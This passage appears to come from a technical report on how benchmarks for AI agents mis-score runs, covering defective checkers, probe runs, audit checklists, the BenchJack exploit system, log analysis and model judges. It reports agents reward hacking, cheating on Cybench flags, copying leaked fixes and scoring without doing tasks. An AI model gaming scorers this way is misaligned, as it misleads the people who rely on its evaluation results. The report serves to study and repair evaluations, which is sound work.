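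Two human annotators independently confirmed all 61 defects from the pictures, and found no valid defects in a random sample of 50 that the reviewer had rejected. The audit may well have missed others, since the model proposed at most four states per task and a defect had to be visible in the pictures to count.

A checker defect affects published results only if real runs trigger it. Song and colleagues therefore repaired the checkers and scored the same runs by released robot models with both the old and new versions. The repaired checkers measure whether the gripper exerts force on the object, test only what the instruction requires, and count a success only if it lasts for one second.

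On RoboTwin 2.0, the repairs changed 3.1% to 5.6% of each model's verdicts and lowered success rates by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. On RoboDojo, they raised success rates by 0.9 to 9.1 points, but that test covered only the 11 tasks with known defects, with ten layouts of each. The largest change was therefore ten runs out of 110, and the effect on the whole benchmark would probably be smaller. The ranking of the models stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

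The effect on a single task can be much larger. In "click bell", the original checker accepts a gripper that stops just above the bell without touching it. With the repaired checker, the success rate of a model called X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes.

Some of the false passes are less serious than they sound. In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the robot was still holding the object when the checker reported success. When Song and colleagues let these runs continue and commanded the gripper to open, the object ended up in the right place every time. The original benchmark stops too early to show whether the robot would have let go.

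### A second look at 150 failed runs

SimAudit looked for states that would expose a fault. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, instead checked whether agents had really failed in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The runs include the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots.

| Benchmark | What the scorer reads | Runs | Agent failures | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear |
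|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its programs | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business system | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with checks on images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | The agent's answer to a question | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
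| All | | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The agent had actually failed in 122 runs, or 81%. In 16 runs it had done the task and the scorer was wrong. Another seven runs used broken tasks that no agent could have completed. In one OSWorld task, for example, the agent must report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into failed search engines and tests meant to block bots. The scoring errors and broken tasks together make up 15.3% of the recorded failures, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

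Checking the final state did not clearly reduce the share of false failures. OSWorld and WorkArena score mainly from the final state, and 8 of their 81 recorded failures (9.9%) were false. In the three benchmarks that rely partly or wholly on the agent's answer, 8 of 69 (11.6%) were false. The tasks differ too much for a controlled comparison, but OSWorld's eight cases show a weakness of checking against a fixed expected state, because the agents had found valid solutions that the checks did not allow for.

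WorkArena had no false failures in 24 runs, perhaps because its tasks concern specific fields in business records and leave little room for alternative solutions. With so few runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 12%.

The labels are also uncertain. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the four reviewers' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts or broken tasks ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, the number of false failures found by one model fell from 14 to 8, and the number found by the other fell from 10 to 6.

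A sample of failures cannot reveal false passes, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, so the audit would have missed any run that passed even though the agent did nothing useful. Correcting the 16 false failures would raise the agents' scores, but an unknown number of passes might also be wrong, so the audit cannot show whether the published scores are too low or too high.

### Verdicts in τ²-bench and Tool-Veritas

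Vaghasiya and colleagues examined passes as well as failures. Three experts reviewed 112 τ²-bench runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 and disagreed with 11 of the official verdicts. Eight were false failures and three were false passes.

In one of the false failures, the agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. The customer was cancelling two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of two reservations at $402 and $306. The scorer searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling. The run failed even though the state check was correct, because it also had to pass a text check with a wrong reference answer.

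One of the false passes resembles the do-nothing result. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning either. The run passed because the expected final state was an unchanged database. The experts judged that the agent should have made the returns. But the pass would be correct if the task's author intended the agent to hand over this request.

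Vaghasiya and colleagues also compared the verdicts of their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, with those of experts. Across 70 tasks and six models, the benchmark agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. All 19 errors were false failures, meaning the benchmark failed runs that the experts passed. The model judge runs only after the benchmark's state checks pass, and it rejected only two runs, so the state checks must have caused at least 17 of the errors.

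Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no false failures, while GPT-4o-mini had six. According to the benchmark, GLM-5 completed 62 tasks and GPT-4o-mini 58, but the experts passed both models on 64, so the difference between them was due entirely to the scorer.

The developers found no false passes, which is encouraging, but they were testing their own benchmark. The six models also attempted the same 70 tasks, so a condition missing from the checks would go unnoticed if no agent violated it. Vaghasiya and colleagues caution against a direct comparison with τ²-bench because the tasks and models differed.

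### Which errors disappear

Reading the final state avoids the errors that come from accepting a message as proof of a change. If the task requires a new record, an agent fails if it only claims to have created the record or if its call returned an error. An agent that created the record passes this part of the task, however it describes its work. This requires tools that write to the state correctly and a scorer that reads the effect of an action rather than a stored command.

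A check that reads the final state can still define success incorrectly. Its author can leave out a condition, which lets bad runs pass, or require something the user never asked for, which fails good ones. SimAudit found both mistakes in simulators where the checkers had access to the position of every object, so better access to the state would not have prevented them. Checking the full state difference catches more side effects, but it is also more likely to reject a good solution that the author did not expect.

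Checking the final state also does not fix broken tasks, and it misses anything the state does not record, including what the agent told the user and whether it asked before acting. For a task like the calendar request, the scorer therefore needs a state comparison that accepts several good outcomes, and separate checks on the reply and the order of events.

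## Testing a scorer with runs whose outcome is known

A developer can test a scorer with probes, which are prepared runs or submissions that someone has already judged to be successes or failures. The developer feeds each probe to the scorer and compares the verdict with the known answer. The audit of ComtradeBench used empty, invented and correct files as probes. No agent has to attempt the task, so the test takes little compute and a wrong verdict points to a fault in the scorer.

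### Eight probes for the order-4417 task

In the earlier example, an agent has to cancel order 4417 and tell the customer that the refund is $52.10. The following probes cover the common faults in scoring such a task.

| Probe | What happens in the run | Correct verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | The agent makes no calls and writes nothing | fail | The scorer accepts an unchanged database |
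| Empty output | The agent cancels 4417 but sends an empty reply | fail | The scorer ignores the reply |
| Fabricated data | The agent makes no calls, then reports a cancellation and an invented refund of $48.75 | fail | The scorer checks the form of the reply but not its truth |
| Every answer listed | The agent cancels 4417, then lists the refund for every order without saying which one applies | fail | The text check ignores surplus answers |
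| Failed call, then a claim | The cancel call returns an error, and the agent reports a cancellation and a refund of $52.10 | fail | The scorer relies on the request or on the agent's account of it |
| One value corrupted | The run is correct except that the database records a refund of $25.10 | fail | The scorer checks the order's status but not the amount |
| Reworded | The run is correct, but the agent writes "fifty-two dollars and ten cents" | pass | The text check accepts only one way of writing the amount |
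| Another route | The first cancel call meets a temporary error, the second succeeds, and the agent states the refund | pass | The scorer requires a particular number or order of calls |

A scorer that compares the whole database, including the refund amount, and also searches the reply for "$52.10" gives the correct verdict on six of the eight probes. It wrongly passes the list of refunds and wrongly fails the reworded reply. Both errors come from the text search, so the developer knows which part to repair. A scorer that checked only for exactly one cancel call would be wrong on five probes.

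Several of these probes differ from a correct run in only one respect, which matters when a scorer combines several checks. If the agent that listed every refund had also left the order unchanged, the database check would have failed the run and hidden the fault in the text search.

A scorer can easily reject the no-action probe here because the task requires a change. The probe is more useful for tasks where the database should stay unchanged, such as the impossible requests in τ-bench.

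The set does not test whether the scorer detects damage to other records. To test that, the developer would need to add a run like the earlier one in which the agent also cancelled order 4418.

### Correct runs and near misses

The most obvious correct run is the author's reference solution. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, ran its tests on every reference solution in two grading runs, and all 220 executions passed. If a reference solution fails, either the scorer or the reference is broken. But authors often write a scorer with the reference in front of them, so a pass is little evidence that the scorer will accept other good solutions.

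*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in the scorers for its own tasks. Of these, 24 made a scorer reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model.

They therefore added a probe that solves each case using exactly the method prescribed in the agent's specification. This can reveal a target that the method cannot reach. They also recommend comparing solutions from separate attempts. If several match each other but not the answer key, the key may be wrong.

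Near misses are the most informative incorrect runs. *AfterVibe* (2026) tested a code grader on 72 tasks, chosen because the grader accepted their correct solutions. The grader passed none of the code from before the requested change, 1.4% of code from a different task, and 47% of partial solutions. A developer who had tested only the first two kinds would have thought the grader was almost perfect.

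One way to make a near miss is to remove a step from a good run. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this to decide which official scorers are reliable enough to serve as a standard. For τ²-bench, its probes include an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run.

They also test the probes by deleting one check from a scorer and seeing whether any probe exposes the deletion. If none does, the set cannot show whether that check works. Another test repeats the scoring three times to see whether the verdicts agree.

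The label on a probe can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) warns that a constructed case may not change the solution in the way its maker intended. For example, removing the last write from a run makes the run a failure only if the task needed that write. When a scorer's result differs from a probe's label, someone has to find out which is wrong. In *Veritas*, people do this by hand.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

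A developer has to suspect a fault before writing a probe for it. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues built from their own experience, earlier reports of faults and a study of 17 widely used benchmarks, is a guide to where faults are likely. Its 43 items fall into three parts:

- Task validity (10 items) covers the tools, the environment and the way the tasks are built. Developers should, for instance, clear old data between tasks, keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach and supply a program that can solve each task.
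- Outcome validity (20 items) depends on the method of scoring. A string search should handle negation and long lists of answers. A state comparison should accept every good end state and also cover records that ought to stay the same. A model judge needs evidence that it is accurate.
- Reporting (13 items) asks developers to publish their code and data, estimate the effect of flaws they cannot remove, and give measures of statistical uncertainty.

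Each satisfied item earns one point. The project's website, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives the results as percentages:

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 92.3 |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| GAIA | 100 | 60 | 53.8 |
| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 |
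| SWE-Lancer | 50 | 80 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 30.8 |
| BIRD | 50 | 60 | 46.2 |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | 0 | 80 | 53.8 |

All ten benchmarks also fall short on reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. τ-bench received full marks for task validity, which supports treating the silent agent's passes as a scoring error.

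These percentages count the items a benchmark satisfies, so they are a poor guide to the size of the resulting errors. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, scores 80% for task validity, but a flaw behind one of the items it fails lets an agent score 100% without doing any of the jobs. WebArena has the lowest score for task validity and 50% for outcome validity, yet the estimated effect of its text scoring is at most 5.2 percentage points.

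### What changed in CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, their own benchmark of web attacks. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the changes.

The largest change concerned attacks that infer a database's contents from delays in its responses. The old scorer accepted a delay command that had never run. The new one requires the agent to extract data from a particular column, which is much harder to do without a working attack. This change affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points. The checklist paper's reported 33-point reduction in overestimation comes from this change.

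The developers also changed the scoring of attacks in which the agent must make the web application contact a forbidden server. The old scorer checked only whether something had contacted the server, so it also passed agents that had contacted the server themselves. The server now accepts traffic only from the application. This change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 points. In two other tasks, the developers corrected a check that had counted a failed login as a success.

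The developers found the fault in the server check through ordinary runs. They noticed that an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept succeeding at a difficult task, so they read its runs and found the direct connection. The checklist recommends looking for odd results like this in pilot experiments.

The 33-point fall is the largest reported, not an average. The new database check is also stricter than the old one. Some of the runs that now fail may have included a real delay attack that stopped before reading any data. Those would still be false passes, because the task was to extract data, but the agent would have got further than in a run where the command never executed.

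### BenchJack's three stages

Checking a benchmark by hand takes expert time, and each new version needs another check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, present BenchJack, a system from May 2026 that gives this work to a coding agent. It has three stages:

1. Reconnaissance. The agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions and maps every point at which data under an agent's control reaches the scorer.
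2. Flaw scan. It works through eight classes of flaw and records the location, severity and affected tasks for each finding.
3. Exploit construction. It writes a program that seeks the highest possible score without doing the tasks, and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The program may use only information and actions that an agent would have during a real evaluation, and may not alter the benchmark beforehand.

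Two of the eight classes cover the kind of scoring error this report is about. Weak string matching means the scorer accepts loosely matching text without confirming that the agent gave the right answer. Gaps in evaluation logic mean the scorer skips a check or passes a run by default, for instance by not counting a missing score as a failure. The other classes are mostly security problems, such as answers the agent can access or a scorer that relies on results the agent could have altered.

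BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, where the program got credit for fewer than 90% of them.

We can learn little about string matching from most of these scores. Weak string matching was a main flaw only in WebArena, and gaps in evaluation logic were a main flaw only in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In both benchmarks, the agent could also access the correct answers. In the other eight, the main flaws were poor separation between agent and scorer, misplaced trust in results, or unsafe handling of the agent's input. Weak string matching is also among the less severe flaws in BenchJack's ratings.

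MLE-bench had the highest total score on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, with full marks for outcome validity. But that part of the checklist doesn't cover what a scorer does when it crashes. Running a program designed to obtain points can expose faults that a checklist omits.

The figures have limits. For benchmarks that are expensive to run, BenchJack may test its program on a sample of only five to ten tasks. The count of 219 comes from the coding agent's own findings, and a successful program confirms only the flaws it uses.

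Wang, Li and colleagues also turned their flaw classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Under the checklist, developers should test a scorer with inputs that should not match, and keep crashed runs in the total when they calculate a success rate. They should also run an agent that returns only empty responses, and treat any score above zero as a flaw. This rule would have caught the impossible tasks in τ-bench before release.

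### Repairing a benchmark in rounds

BenchJack can also test repairs. A second coding agent receives the successful program and the list of flaws, then changes the benchmark to block them. BenchJack then audits the new version and tries to find another way to score without doing the tasks.

After one repair, the original programs almost always stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, only four repairs had reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. It found new ways around the repairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices that small code changes can't correct, such as letting the agent and the scorer share an environment.

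They then ran three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks with sounder designs. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% (somewhat less for AgentBench) to under 10% on all four, and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These four had already responded well to a single repair, so the result doesn't predict how other benchmarks would respond.

A rate of zero means BenchJack found no further method, but a different auditor might still find one. It also doesn't show that the repaired scorer accepts good work, because a scorer that failed every run would have a rate of zero too. So the correct probes, such as the reworded reply and the other route, matter as much after a repair as the incorrect ones.

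### Automated Benchmark Auditing

BenchJack looks for ways to score without doing a task. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, also from May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues look for any fault that makes a task unfair, including faults that cause good work to fail.

The system uses two agents. A collector downloads the benchmark and puts each task's instructions, tests, reference solution and other files into a common format. An auditor then reads these files and reports problems with the instructions, the environment or the evaluation. For each problem, it must cite the supporting files and suggest a repair. The auditor sees only the task files in static mode, but in trajectory mode it also reads recorded runs and their test results.

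The auditor rates severity by imagining that five experienced developers receive only the task's instructions and asking whether most of them could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. A problem is minor if a competent developer could overcome it with some investigation. It is major if no amount of expertise could overcome it, or if a test is far too narrow or far too broad. A clear but difficult task has no problem on this scale.

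The static audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, many of which do not involve agents. It reported a major problem in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those from agent and tool-use benchmarks. Both figures include unclear instructions and broken environments, so neither is a rate of scoring errors.

People then checked samples of the findings:

| Sample | Findings checked | Correct | Correct or partly correct |
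|---|---|---|---|
| Major problems, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor problems, static mode | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major problems, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

So about one in four major findings in static mode was not fully correct. With a sample of 56 findings, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%. The sample came from prominent benchmarks, so this estimate may not apply to the other 156. A developer can use the findings as a list of places to look, but should not delete tasks based on them alone.

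Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also measured how many problems the auditor missed, which precision does not show. They compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. The repairs addressed 21 distinct problems. In trajectory mode, the audit found 14 of them in full and three in part.

Such an audit can miss some faults because the auditor reads the tasks and their tests but does not run the tools. In static mode, it found no major problem in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, but the contract checks described earlier found that a tool in the same environment adds data to suspended phone lines. Similarly, SimAudit found many of its false passes only by putting a simulator into unusual states.

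### From a faulty scorer to an inflated score

Audits like these often lead people to conclude that published scores are too high. The argument runs as follows:

1. The scorer would pass some runs in which the agent did not do the task.
2. Such runs occurred among those behind the published score, and they outnumbered the good runs that the scorer failed.
3. The published score is therefore too high.

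A probe establishes only the first statement. The second is usually missing, and without it the conclusion does not follow. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) makes part of this point with the example of an exposed file, which does not invalidate a run if the agent never uses it. The paper measures the effect of a shortcut as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score the agent would have obtained without it. For a BenchJack program, S_intended is practically zero because the program never attempts the task, so G can be close to 100 percentage points. For a published agent that never used the shortcut, G is zero.

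There is good evidence that agents take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, pursuing the score without doing the intended work. Prompts that stressed valid methods reduced this share by only 6.2 percentage points. *BAITBENCH* calls its result a lower bound, but this is doubtful for other benchmarks, where a shortcut may not exist or may be much harder to find.

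Evidence from real submissions is more direct. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model that got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying fixes from the software's history. Its claimed score was 81.4%, but should have been about 61% if it could not have solved any of those tasks itself. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from an earlier study on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, and found that weak tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. They also cite work reporting that insufficient tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect.

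An agent doesn't need to intend any of this. The models whose code passed KernelBench's tests may have written faulty code by mistake, which the tests did not catch. The agents that connected directly in CVE-Bench may also have misunderstood what the task required. For scorers that search for keywords or count records, accidental passes may well be more common than deliberate ones, since most documented deliberate cases involve leaked answers or interference with the scorer.

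*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), however, found no significant reward hacking by two coding models on corrected benchmarks. It states that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable in their official versions. The developers removed one source of leaked answers, ran their models on the corrected versions, and checked the runs with a model judge and by hand. A vulnerable benchmark can therefore still yield a sound score once someone has repaired it and checked the runs. This does not make the official versions harmless, and the report also mentions evidence of exploitation on public leaderboards.

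Scores can also be too low. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues dropped the tasks their audit had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Agents had therefore done worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest, which would happen if many of those tasks were impossible or had tests that were too strict. Scores would also rise if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for broken ones, though its severity scale is meant to prevent this. Dropping tasks also does not remove any false passes on the remaining tasks.

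To learn what a score leaves out, researchers have to examine the runs that produced it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, checks its runs for deliberate exploitation. Language models read every run, and a person checks each counted finding against the agent's commands. An attempt counts only if the commands show its purpose. The audit excludes runs in which the developers had told an agent to attack the benchmark, and it lists 11 borderline cases separately.

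A count of deliberate attempts would still miss accidental passes and wrongly failed runs. Researchers can include them by repairing the scorer and applying it to the original runs, as the audit of robot simulators did.

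## Human labels, log reading and model judges

To estimate how often a scorer errs on the runs behind a published score, people have to examine a sample of those runs and decide for themselves whether the agent did the task. This is slow, so researchers often have language models do part of the reading, but the models' verdicts also need checking.

### Estimating error rates from a sample

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 recorded runs, of which the scorer passed 1,000 and failed 9,000. A random sample of 120 runs would contain only about 12 passes, too few to estimate the false-pass rate well. It is better to sample 60 passes and 60 failures and report the two groups separately.

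The labellers work from a written definition of success. They need to see the state after the run as well as the transcript, because a false success message can mislead a person as easily as a program. They should not see the score, since someone who knows a run passed may look less carefully for faults. Shuffling the 120 runs together helps hide the score.

Two people should label each run independently, because their disagreements show how clear the definition is. For Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues had two doctoral students label every case in their human studies. The students first practised on shared examples, then worked from written instructions without seeing the automatic grade.

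Suppose the labellers find three false passes and nine false failures:

| Sample | Wrong verdicts | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 passes | 3 | 5% | 2% to 14% |
| 60 failures | 9 | 15% | 8% to 26% |

An error rate is also hard to interpret unless readers know what it is a share of. Applied to all 10,000 runs, these estimates give 50 false passes and 1,350 false failures. About 2,300 runs then did the task, so the false failures are 59% of the successful runs but 15% of the runs the scorer failed.

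### The rule of three

If the labellers find no false pass among the 60, the estimate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher. When a share p of all passes is false, the chance of drawing n passes without a single false one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

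p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which gives a limit of 3/60, or 5%, for 60 passes (the exact figure is 4.9%). Even if the labellers find no false passes among the 60, the true rate could still be one in 20. To bring the limit down to 1%, they would have to read about 300 passes without finding a false one. By the same rule, the 24 correctly failed WorkArena runs in the audit of computer-use agents described earlier are compatible with a false-failure rate of about 12%.

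The rule is valid only if the runs are independent. If the 60 passes come from ten tasks with six runs each, one faulty check could affect six runs at once, so the sample provides less evidence than 60 independent runs would. Drawing each run from a different task avoids this problem.

Labels also contain errors that confidence intervals don't account for. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled the same 100 runs with good but imperfect agreement (a multi-rater kappa of 0.782). Majority voting removes some individual mistakes, but it doesn't help if all the labellers misread the task in the same way.

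### Reading logs

When a label shows that a verdict was wrong, the log of the run often shows why. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define log analysis as the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. They use it to examine whether the score reflects the agent's capability, whether that capability would carry over to real use, and whether the agent did anything dangerous during the run.

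Many of the reported cases are scores that were too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict limits on numerical answers in CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a security benchmark by 10% just by installing misssoftware packages, and the UK AI Security Institute found that some apparent failures on a security evaluation were refusals to do the task. A table of passes and failures would not show any of these faults.

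Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Decide which question the analysis should answer. To show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, a few confirmed cases are enough, but an estimate of how often something happens needs a classifier with known errors in both directions.
2. Check that the logs contain the necessary evidence. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing all of its instructions.
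3. Write a rubric, which is a decision procedure for labelling the runs, and test its labels against human ones on runs that played no part in writing it.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs cannot have raised the score.

They demonstrate this on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with 13 models. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse, since either pattern may point to a flawed task. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the logs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether each failure was the benchmark's fault. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

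They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the written policy, for instance by expecting a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. They measured pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. The average across models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the average on the 25 faulty tasks must have been about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0).

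This is strong evidence that the faulty tasks lowered the scores, but it covers only one kind of error. The rubric excludes any run the benchmark had passed, so it could not detect false passes like the do-nothing agent's. The search also started from tasks with very low success rates. If the researchers mistook a few hard tasks for faulty ones, removing them would also raise the average.

The models alone would have been poor auditors:

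| Who checked the 50 tasks | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by hand | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| A separate manual check at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The "false alarms" and "missed" columns treat the manual check by Kirgis and colleagues as correct. The models flagged nearly all the tasks that this check found faulty, but they also flagged many that people considered sound, so they are useful for choosing which tasks to examine. The two human checks agreed on 41 of 50 tasks, which shows that people also differ on whether a task is fair. The researchers checked the tasks after the models had labelled them, which may have inflated the agreement between the models and the people.

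In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had about the same pass^5. A better answer key would not have revealed this difference, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that careful benchmark design can't replace log analysis, because no designer can foresee everything a capable agent will do. Their own case supports this only in part. Someone could discover that the answer key contradicts the policy by comparing the two documents, but discovering that the simulated customer confused the direction of a flight requires a log, because the mistake happened during the conversation.

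Another objection is that reading long logs requires model judges, which bring back the problem of unreliable scoring. Recognising a behaviour in a finished log is plausibly easier than carrying out the task, but the 12 false alarms from GPT-5 show that model judges can still be unreliable.

### A correct flag that the agent did not earn

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the string check reliably shows that the agent has the flag, but not how the agent got it. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Every Model Cheats*. They ran 22 models on each of 23 Cybench security challenges under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 1,518 recorded runs. One set didn't mention cheating, another forbade it, and the strictest also listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

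A language model read each transcript for signs that the agent had tried to get the flag without solving the challenge. A separate program searched for known patterns, because the model tended to overlook such signs in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The model then reconsidered the cases where the two differed, and a person settled the rest. The team excluded 23 runs because one model stopped without making a real attempt.

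| Instruction about cheating | Runs | Passed | Passed with no sign of cheating | Pass rate | Clean-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 210 | 132 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Forbidden | 483 | 204 | 174 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Forbidden, with list and threat | 506 | 185 | 174 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Without an instruction, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved some sign of cheating, and the gap between the two rates is 15 percentage points. The flag check worked correctly in all 210, but a submitted flag did not always show that the agent could solve the challenge, which is a problem of task validity. Cybench got full marks for task validity on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, but Kouremetis and colleagues ran its challenges in their own harness, which gave the agents access to the web. A benchmark's validity can therefore depend on the tools an evaluator adds.

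In the first condition, nobody had told the agents that any method was off limits, so it is debatable whether these runs were cheating. Either way, the result is misleading as a measure of security skill.

Kouremetis and colleagues go too far in attributing the 15-point gap entirely to cheating. They count a pass as unearned if the run contains any sign of an attempt to cheat, even if the attempt yielded nothing and the agent went on to solve the challenge properly. The 26.1% is also not a limit on what the agents could do. Without an instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only eight of them cleanly. When the instructions forbade cheating, it passed 20, all cleanly. Two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance, so the rise of 12 clean passes is unlikely to be luck.

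The fourth step from Kirgis and colleagues is useful here. In the first condition, 167 runs showed an attempt to cheat, and 78 of them passed (47%). The other 89 failed, so the attempt had no effect on their scores. Of the 339 runs without an attempt, 132 passed (39%). The ratio of the two pass rates is only 1.2, but it does not measure how much cheating helped, because agents may have been more likely to try it on challenges they could not otherwise solve.

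Some of the difference from earlier work comes from how cheating is defined. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a previous audit that found cheating in only 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. That audit counted confirmed cases in which the shortcut had worked, while Kouremetis and colleagues also count searches that show an intention to cheat.

The researchers' own error rate is unknown. They did not test the model judge separately on these transcripts, and when the model and the program both found nothing, the pipeline accepted the run as clean without a full human reading. A blind review of 60 such runs would take little work. If it found no sign of cheating, the rule of three would limit the share of missed cases to about 5%. The researchers work at Dreadnode, a security company, which is another reason for an independent check.

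### Judges that see the text, the trajectory or the environment

A model judge can replace a string rule because it recognises a correct answer in any wording. In AgentProp-Bench, for example, model judges agreed with human labels much more closely than the substring rule did. A judge's reliability depends largely on the evidence it receives.

In the order-4417 task, a judge given only the agent's closing message cannot check a claim that the order was cancelled. A judge given the whole trajectory can detect a missing or failed call, but only a judge that looks up the order can detect a phantom effect.

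*MM-ToolSandBox* uses a judge that reads the trajectory. Its tasks ask an agent to act on photographs, documents and screenshots through simulated phone apps. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and passes a run only if it meets five criteria, such as completing the task and causing no side effects. The published figures for the 100 runs with human labels imply these counts:

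| | Human majority: pass | Human majority: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Judge: fail | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The judge agreed with the human majority on 86 of the 100 runs, for a kappa of 0.709. Two of its 34 passes were wrong (6%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 19%), and so were 12 of its 66 failures (18%, interval 11% to 29%). It was therefore too strict, passing 34% of the runs while the human majority passed 44%.

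*MM-ToolSandBox* concludes that its success rates are a lower bound on true performance. It would be safer to call them probably too low, because the figures come from one sample and the judge may be stricter with some agents than with others. The developers also chose this judge from three candidates for its high agreement with human experts and low rate of false passes. If they used the same runs to choose the judge and to test it, the results would look slightly better than they should.

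In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools, to test whether inspecting the environment helps. They collected 516 runs from 155 tasks in web search, data systems and office programs. For the data system and office tasks, they replayed each agent's actions to restore the final state, so the judge could open the files, query the database or look at the screen. The table gives the F1 of each judge's verdicts, multiplied by 100.

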